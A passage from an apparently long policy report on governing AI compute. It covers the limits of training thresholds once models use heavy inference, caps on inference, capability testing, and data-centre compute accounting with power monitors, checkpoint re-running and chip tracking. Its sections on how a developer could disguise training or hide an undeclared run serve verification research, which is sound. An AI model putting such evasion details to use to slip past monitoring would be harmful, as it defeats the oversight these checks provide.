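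But four tenfold increases may be more than a model can use. Ord acknowledges that performance often stops improving after a few, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes scores typically levelling off as models think for longer. Extra inference also helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. So his example shows what could happen on favourable tasks, but it does not make every model above 10^24 operations equivalent to one above 10^27.

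The cost depends on how many tasks get this treatment. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from the invented model takes 8 × 10^14 operations. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 8 × 10^18 operations, or about 5.6 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which a small company could easily afford for an important question.

Doing the same for every customer would be impossible. At 40% utilisation, the developer needs about 4,700 H100s to process its 200 billion tokens a day. Multiplying that by 10,000 gives 47 million, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power. Ord expects such large increases to appear first on a few important tasks. He notes that this could be enough for someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons.

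Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon training thresholds. Models with a lot of training can use extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training. This is a good argument for keeping a threshold to find the leading models, but that threshold could miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous at one task.

### Limits on inference

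Ord suggests, among other options, keeping a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained further to use large amounts of inference. Purchase records would help as little with the lower threshold as with the proposed treaty's ban, which starts at the same level. If most new language models have had reasoning training, the training condition would exclude few of them. Ord warns that the change would make the rules more complex.

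Purchase records could be much more useful for a limit on inference capacity, since the chips a company has available restrict how much inference it can run as well as how much training. The invented developer's 20,000 chips can perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day at their 16-bit peak. That is enough for at most 2.1 trillion tokens a day with the 400-billion-parameter model, or about 4.3 trillion with 8-bit numbers. An official could calculate these maximums without seeing any customer's questions. They would be ten times higher for a model with a tenth as many active parameters.

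Such a cap would limit how many copies of a model a company can run at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The cap would matter if regulators were worried about a company using millions of copies for research or cyberattacks. It wouldn't stop someone with a few chips from using 5.6 chip-hours on one dangerous question.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that high inference demands could push users towards cloud services, where providers can check their identity. Ord expects customer checks and export controls to become less effective, because inference is easier than training to split among many providers. Both could be right, since a company serving millions of people will need many chips for a long time, while one difficult task may look like an ordinary small rental in cloud records.

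Providers could instead limit how much inference each customer uses. Ansari rates such limits as ready to deploy, because the services he examined already restrict how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given period. But a determined customer could open several accounts, and a service's limits don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own chips. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting inference, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are mostly one researcher's judgements, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

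Detailed inference records are also more intrusive than training records because they can reveal what individual people asked, while a training log concerns one developer's work. To enforce a capacity limit, officials need only totals, which they could compare with the number of chips. Checking on site whether the chips were used for training or for serving customers is a separate task.

### Testing models with scaffolding attached

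Capability tests address the problem more directly because they measure what the model can do with its tools. Ord wants regulators to give models a substantial inference budget in these tests, and notes that the European code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference into account. He thinks the Commission's power to designate models would allow a capability-based threshold in Europe, but that California's SB 53 wouldn't.

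A useful test result has to specify the scaffolding and the inference budget. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both of its harnesses. Regulators could similarly use a common setup to compare models and the developer's best setup to judge what a model can do. ARC Prize's 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort cost about $359,000 in total. A regulator could afford that for a few leading models, but probably not for every fine-tuned version.

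Even an expensive test shows only what the model could do with the methods the testers tried. Someone may write better scaffolding after release, and nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. They don't know how much further improvement to expect, so it would be hard to decide how large to make the buffer.

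Purchase records are of little use in these tests. They can show how much inference a company could afford to use on a task, which may help testers choose a realistic budget, but they can't show how good the company's scaffolding is.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Another option is to place duties on companies that develop advanced AI, without deciding how much computation belongs to each model. Ord sees a case for this because a company could use large amounts of inference to improve models it hasn't released. He reads the European threshold as requiring oversight only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis that reads the act more broadly, as covering systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. Ord would like companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

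Purchase and rental records are well suited to this approach. For example, a law could apply to any AI developer that has more than 8,000 H100-equivalents, owned or rented. It would cover the invented developer however it divided its chips between training and inference. The law would still need to define "AI developer" so that it excludes cloud companies that only rent out chips. SB 53 already combines the two approaches to some extent. According to Ord, it uses both revenue and training compute to decide which companies have transparency duties.

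A rule based on chip holdings would miss the software company with 100 H100s that downloaded the hypothetical model, even if the company built better scaffolding than the original developer. The writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI suggest that governments could also regulate the riskiest applications. A rule on software that controls laboratory equipment, for instance, could apply to this company however few chips it had.

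## Measuring use at the data centre

An H100 does much the same arithmetic whether it is training a model or answering customers, so inspectors can't tell which it is doing by looking at it. They can instead try to account for the chips' time through compute accounting, which compares the total use of a set of chips with the uses that the developer has declared. If the declared uses that inspectors confirm cover nearly all of the total, too little remains for a large undeclared training run.

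*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in detail, and Scher and Thiergart give a shorter version. Both address treaties between rival states, where a government might help deceive the inspectors. A national regulator could use most of the same steps with less elaborate security.

### Counting the chips and keeping them in place

The inspectors start with the operator's list of chips, which should agree with the account built from purchase records. They find the chips in the building, read their unique identifiers and compare them with the list. A random sample is enough. If a fraction p of the listed chips is missing, the probability that a sample of k chips includes at least one missing chip is

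1 − (1 − p)^k

If 200 of the invented developer's 20,000 chips were gone, a sample of 300 would reveal it with a probability of about 95%.

Sampling chips from the list can't reveal chips that aren't on it. To find unlisted chips, Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear plants and visit them during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. At a data centre, inspectors would also look for power cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

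Between visits, cameras can record the chips, seals can show whether somebody has opened a server, and guards can check what passes through the gates. The START nuclear arms treaty had similar provisions for continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think that inspections could begin immediately because they need no new technology. Inspectors would see the building and its equipment but none of the developer's code, so a company would reveal little confidential information, though a government may still object to foreign inspectors on its territory.

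### Measuring how much the chips did

Active chip-hours are the easiest total to measure. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when the server's chips were working. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole building, but their readings would include cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip separately would be more precise but might require changes to the servers.

Operations are much harder to measure. In principle, inspectors can estimate them by multiplying the energy a chip uses by the operations it performs per joule. But the operations per joule depend on the number format, the traffic between the chip and its memory, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, even the time of day changed the training speed by 1–2%.

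Baker and colleagues think inspectors could model this relationship quite accurately for a known workload. If the inspectors don't know the workload, the same reading may be consistent with 100 operations of one kind or 200 of another. The developer then has to say which kind it ran and produce the results.

### Telling training from inference

Software can classify workloads by their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, on a computer system whose users weren't trying to hide anything. Two tests from 2026 included deliberate disguise. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both classifiers did much worse against some disguises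 absent from their training data, with detection falling below 50% in the worst cases. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% by adding another test.

Scher and Thiergart suggest recording how much power the chips draw during permitted work, such as inference. Inspectors would first get temporary access to the code to confirm what the chips are doing. Afterwards they would need only the power meter, and would ask questions if its readings differed from the recording.

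Kimpson tested this idea on one H200 chip with a 168-million-parameter language model. A probe on the chip's power supply recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The monitor learned only from inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

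The result depends on a good recording. If the recording leaves out some kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. If training happens during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can test the monitor with training they run openly, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

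In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Kimpson's test is a start, but it covers a single chip and a model about 2,400 times smaller than the invented one. If each of the invented developer's 20,000 chips had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 55,000 false alarms a day. Because a large training run needs many chips at once, inspectors could choose to respond only when hundreds of chips raised the alarm together, but nobody has yet shown how well that would work in a real data centre.

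### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A classifier can suggest that a chip was training something, but it doesn't identify the model. To confirm a declared run, inspectors can repeat parts of it. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the code, data and settings, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at regular intervals. The inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and compare their result with the later checkpoint.

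Suppose the invented developer saved a checkpoint every hour, dividing its 90-day run into 2,160 segments. Re-running 22 segments chosen at random would take 352,000 chip-hours, or about 15 days on 1,000 H100s. If a tenth of the segments were false, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of picking at least one false segment. Inference can be checked similarly, by repeating a random sample of customers' requests.

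Repeating the calculation rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips can carry out the steps in slightly different orders and round the numbers differently. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Inspectors also need to know that the developer did the declared work rather than constructing a plausible record afterwards. It helps if training starts from verifiably random parameters and uses the data in a verifiably random order. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its data during the run, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. Baker and colleagues note that these safeguards have had only limited testing.

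Re-running also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets to the computers that do it. Baker and colleagues would use a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the machines and make sure nobody tampers with them, while the developer controls what information leaves the cluster. Ideally, the only output is a short answer, such as whether the segment matched. Customers' requests raise a separate privacy problem, because the developer has to store them in case an inspector wants to repeat them. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters among the tasks still to be done.

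### Why honest figures disagree

Even if re-running confirms a declared run, the declared run's operations may not match those the chips performed. The main reason is recomputation. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results of the forward pass and calculates them again for the backward pass.

**Model utilisation** is the share of a chip's peak performance spent on operations that the model's calculation requires, excluding repeats. **Hardware utilisation** also includes repeats and any other operations the chip performs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A gap that large would take unusually heavy recomputation, since repeating the entire forward pass once adds only a third.

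The 40% in the invented case is model utilisation. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, their hardware utilisation was about 53%, and they performed 6.6 × 10^25 operations for a run of 4.9 × 10^25. The difference of 1.6 × 10^25 is larger than the European threshold, but the declaration is correct because the Commission's rules exempt repeated calculations. Inspectors who ignored recomputation would wrongly accuse the developer of hiding a model, while those who accepted it as an explanation without checking could miss a model that really was hidden.

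### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three methods for comparing total use with declared use. Each needs a different assumption to account for the gap between the computation a model requires and the computation the chips perform.

| Method | Total use | Use explained by declared work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Active chip-hours from meters | Declared operations ÷ (peak speed × model utilisation) | The declared work ran efficiently |
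| Operations | Operations estimated from power and other readings | Declared operations × permitted ratio of hardware to model utilisation | Recomputation stayed within the permitted ratio |
| Sensor signatures | Active chip-hours from meters | Chip-hours with readings that match verified work | Hidden work can't produce the same readings |

With the chip-hour method, inspectors assume a high model utilisation so that a developer working more efficiently than expected would not have spare chip time for an undeclared run. But this penalises less efficient developers. If the inspectors assumed 50% utilisation, they could account for only 27.6 million of the 34.6 million chip-hours used by the hypothetical run, leaving 6.9 million in doubt. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar runs have achieved, or helping developers reach the assumed level, though that help could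 mean giving away technology.

With the operations method, inspectors don't have to guess how efficient a run was, but they do have to limit recomputation. The strictest limit is a ratio of 1, which allows no recomputation and would make training less efficient. A ratio of 4/3 would cover the invented run with its repeated forward pass, but a developer that did the same run without recomputation could then perform another 1.6 × 10^25 operations within the limit. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so the method works better for inference than for training.

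Sensor signatures remove the need to convert power into operations. But a developer might be able to finish the declared work in less time while keeping the readings similar. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical this is. Combining signatures with the chip-hour method would help, because a new technique that made training more efficient might also change its signature.

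Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips, which would make much of this estimation unnecessary. Groups of 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but only slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough for text inference but not for the usual way of training across many groups. Even at its 8-bit peak, a group of 128 H100s can perform only 8.0 × 10^24 operations in a year, so inspectors could rule out a run above the European threshold on that group in that year without knowing what the group did.

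Limiting connection speeds seems the most practical method for chips that a developer uses only for inference. Existing network equipment could enforce the speed limit, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, slow connections might prevent legitimate work with images or video, and better methods of training over them could make the speed limit ineffective. A group of chips could also exceed the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 230 days at 40% utilisation.

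### A year's account for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer's 20,000 chips provide 175.2 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose the inspectors arrive at this account:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 34.6 | 20% | Re-running random segments |
| Inference | 90.0 | 51% | Sensor signatures and repeated requests |
| Experiments | 35.0 | 20% | Job records and re-running a sample |
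| Idle | 10.0 | 6% | Electricity meters |
| Unexplained | 5.6 | 3% | None yet |
| **Total** | **175.2** | **100%** | Number of chips × hours in the year |

With 16-bit numbers, the unexplained time is enough for 8 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^25 at 60%. A hidden run would reach the European threshold of 10^25 at just under 50%, so the inspectors' conclusion depends on how efficient they think such a run could have been. If the developer could have used 8-bit numbers, 25% utilisation would be enough to reach the threshold. The cautious conclusion is that the account doesn't rule out a hidden run above it.

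It is much better at ruling out a run of 10^26 operations. Even at 60% utilisation, such a run would need 47 million chip-hours, which is over a quarter of the year's total and about eight times the unexplained amount. At the theoretical 8-bit peak, it would still need 14 million. The unexplained amount is therefore too small for such a run under either assumption, provided that the other entries are correct.

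The inference entry deserves the closest attention because it is the largest and its efficiency is hard to judge. Suppose the developer can prove that it processed 200 billion tokens a day for customers with its 400-billion-parameter model or older ones of the same size. That is 5.8 × 10^25 operations over the year, which would take 41 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The developer says it used 90 million because its chips achieved only 18% utilisation. If that is false, up to 49 million chip-hours could have been used for something else, nearly nine times the official remainder. Inspectors could check the claim by running the developer's inference software on a few servers under realistic conditions and measuring how many tokens they process in an hour.

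Small exaggerations also add up. If the entries for inference and experiments were each 5% too high, another 6.3 million chip-hours would be available. Together with the remainder, those hours would be enough for 1.7 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. Inspectors should therefore set their limit for unexplained time well below what a prohibited run would need.

Inspectors can use the account to catch lies that are consistent on paper, because a developer that understates its training run to stay below a threshold has to overstate another use of its chips. The false declaration described earlier, which shortened the 90-day run to 17.5 days, would leave another 27.8 million chip-hours to explain at the data centre. The developer would have to add those hours to its entries for inference or experiments, which inspectors can test.

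Baker and colleagues would respond to ambiguous results in stages. Inspectors could first ask for clarification, then investigate particular machines, and later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* more strictly requires the operator to switch the chips off if the available methods can't provide enough assurance, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The draft's limit of 10^24 operations makes a shutdown more likely, since the 5.6 million unexplained chip-hours could be enough for eight runs of that size.

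Even a balanced account doesn't show which model the work belongs to. Sensor readings from generating private synthetic text look like inference, but the European rule counts that work towards the model trained on the text. An official needs the developer's records to move those operations from the inference total to that model's training total.

### Snapshots of the model in the chip's memory

Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should store some of the evidence. Their firmware, or built-in software, would occasionally record a snapshot of the parameters in memory. Because a large model is spread over many chips, each chip would record only part of it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training transcript behind each snapshot. They would re-run parts of the transcript to check that it produces those parameters.

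A snapshot without a convincing transcript would point to an undeclared run, and inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips to find such a snapshot. If a hidden run had used 1,000 of the invented developer's 20,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that every chip in the run recorded a snapshot and nobody altered the records.

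To protect the model, inspectors would receive a hash of each snapshot. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. Inspectors can use it to check that a file the developer produces later matches the snapshot, but they can't reconstruct the parameters from it. The full transcript would still have to go through a secure re-running process.

Shavit presented a design with unsolved technical problems, and in April 2026 Ansari still counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools. The firmware also has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading hardware companies. If the chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

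### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Another approach, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The secure processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip. It could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In some versions, opening the enclosure would destroy the AI chip.

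Such a processor could measure operations much more directly than an electricity meter. It would have access to the developer's secrets, so both sides would need to trust its design. If it could disable a chip, a hostile government might use it for sabotage. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to give approval before the processor disables a chip.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. However, Ansari's 2026 survey cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms still lacked working prototypes, and an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Nobody has published a measurement of how much passing all data through the second processor would slow the chip.

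Some related technology is already in use. With Confidential Computing, a chip runs an approved program on encrypted data and signs the result, so neither side has to show the other its data. The UK's AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Developers have also published a limited tool that signs a certificate describing how a chip produced a model or an answer. A developer could withhold certificates for work it wanted to hide, but if each certificate stated the chip-hours used, compute accounting would reveal the missing hours.

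The security of these features is uncertain. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. This level of security may be acceptable for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but less so for a treaty between rival states.

### Open telemetry

Chips already produce many automatic readings of their own activity, called telemetry. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic to other chips. Collecting these readings costs little and doesn't require access to the model's parameters, though detailed readings might reveal something about a developer's methods.

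Engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to provide evidence against the chip's owner, who can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of three on-chip metering designs against a dishonest operator, but suggests using them first in domestic regulation, where companies are more likely to cooperate.

External sensors are harder for the operator to manipulate, but the developer may worry that they contain spying equipment. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend simple, open-source designs that both sides can inspect. Inspectors could read the stored measurements on site under supervision, so the devices wouldn't need an internet connection. Kimpson has published the data from the H200 test, so other researchers can try different methods on the same recordings. A comparable data set from thousands of chips working together would be much more useful for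 judging whether monitoring works on large training runs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A gateway would hash all this traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer would keep the data and later have to produce any pieces the inspectors chose. If 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors making 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

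The gateway is meant to make it impractical to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables without leaving evidence, though it wouldn't prevent the training itself. It needs guards or cameras to make sure no other connection leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

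### Data centres that nobody declared

All these measurements depend on knowing where the chips are. A developer could account fully for its computing at one data centre and train an undeclared model at another. Baker and colleagues argue that a system of checks is about as reliable as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to cheat will look for the place where it is least likely to get caught. Better meters at declared sites therefore give such a developer more reason to use an undeclared site.

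A hidden site can be small. The 800 or so H100s that can reach the European threshold in a year would draw only about 1.1 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and probably only a small share of them contain AI chips. Satellite images can show a building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but they can't reliably distinguish AI chips from other computers. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if inspectors only need to find sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw around 70 megawatts.

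Inspectors can combine several weaker clues. Electricity data may reveal an unexpected load, and suppliers know where they delivered cooling and power equipment. Employees may report a secret project, or intelligence agencies may learn of it. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so keeping a comparable project secret would require many people to stay silent. A small, carefully chosen team would be harder to detect, and developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

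Tracing chips from the factory is more promising than searching for buildings, because a missing batch gives inspectors something to investigate even before they know where it went. Under the proposed treaty, however, they would have to look for batches as small as 80 H100s, which would draw only about 110 kilowatts.
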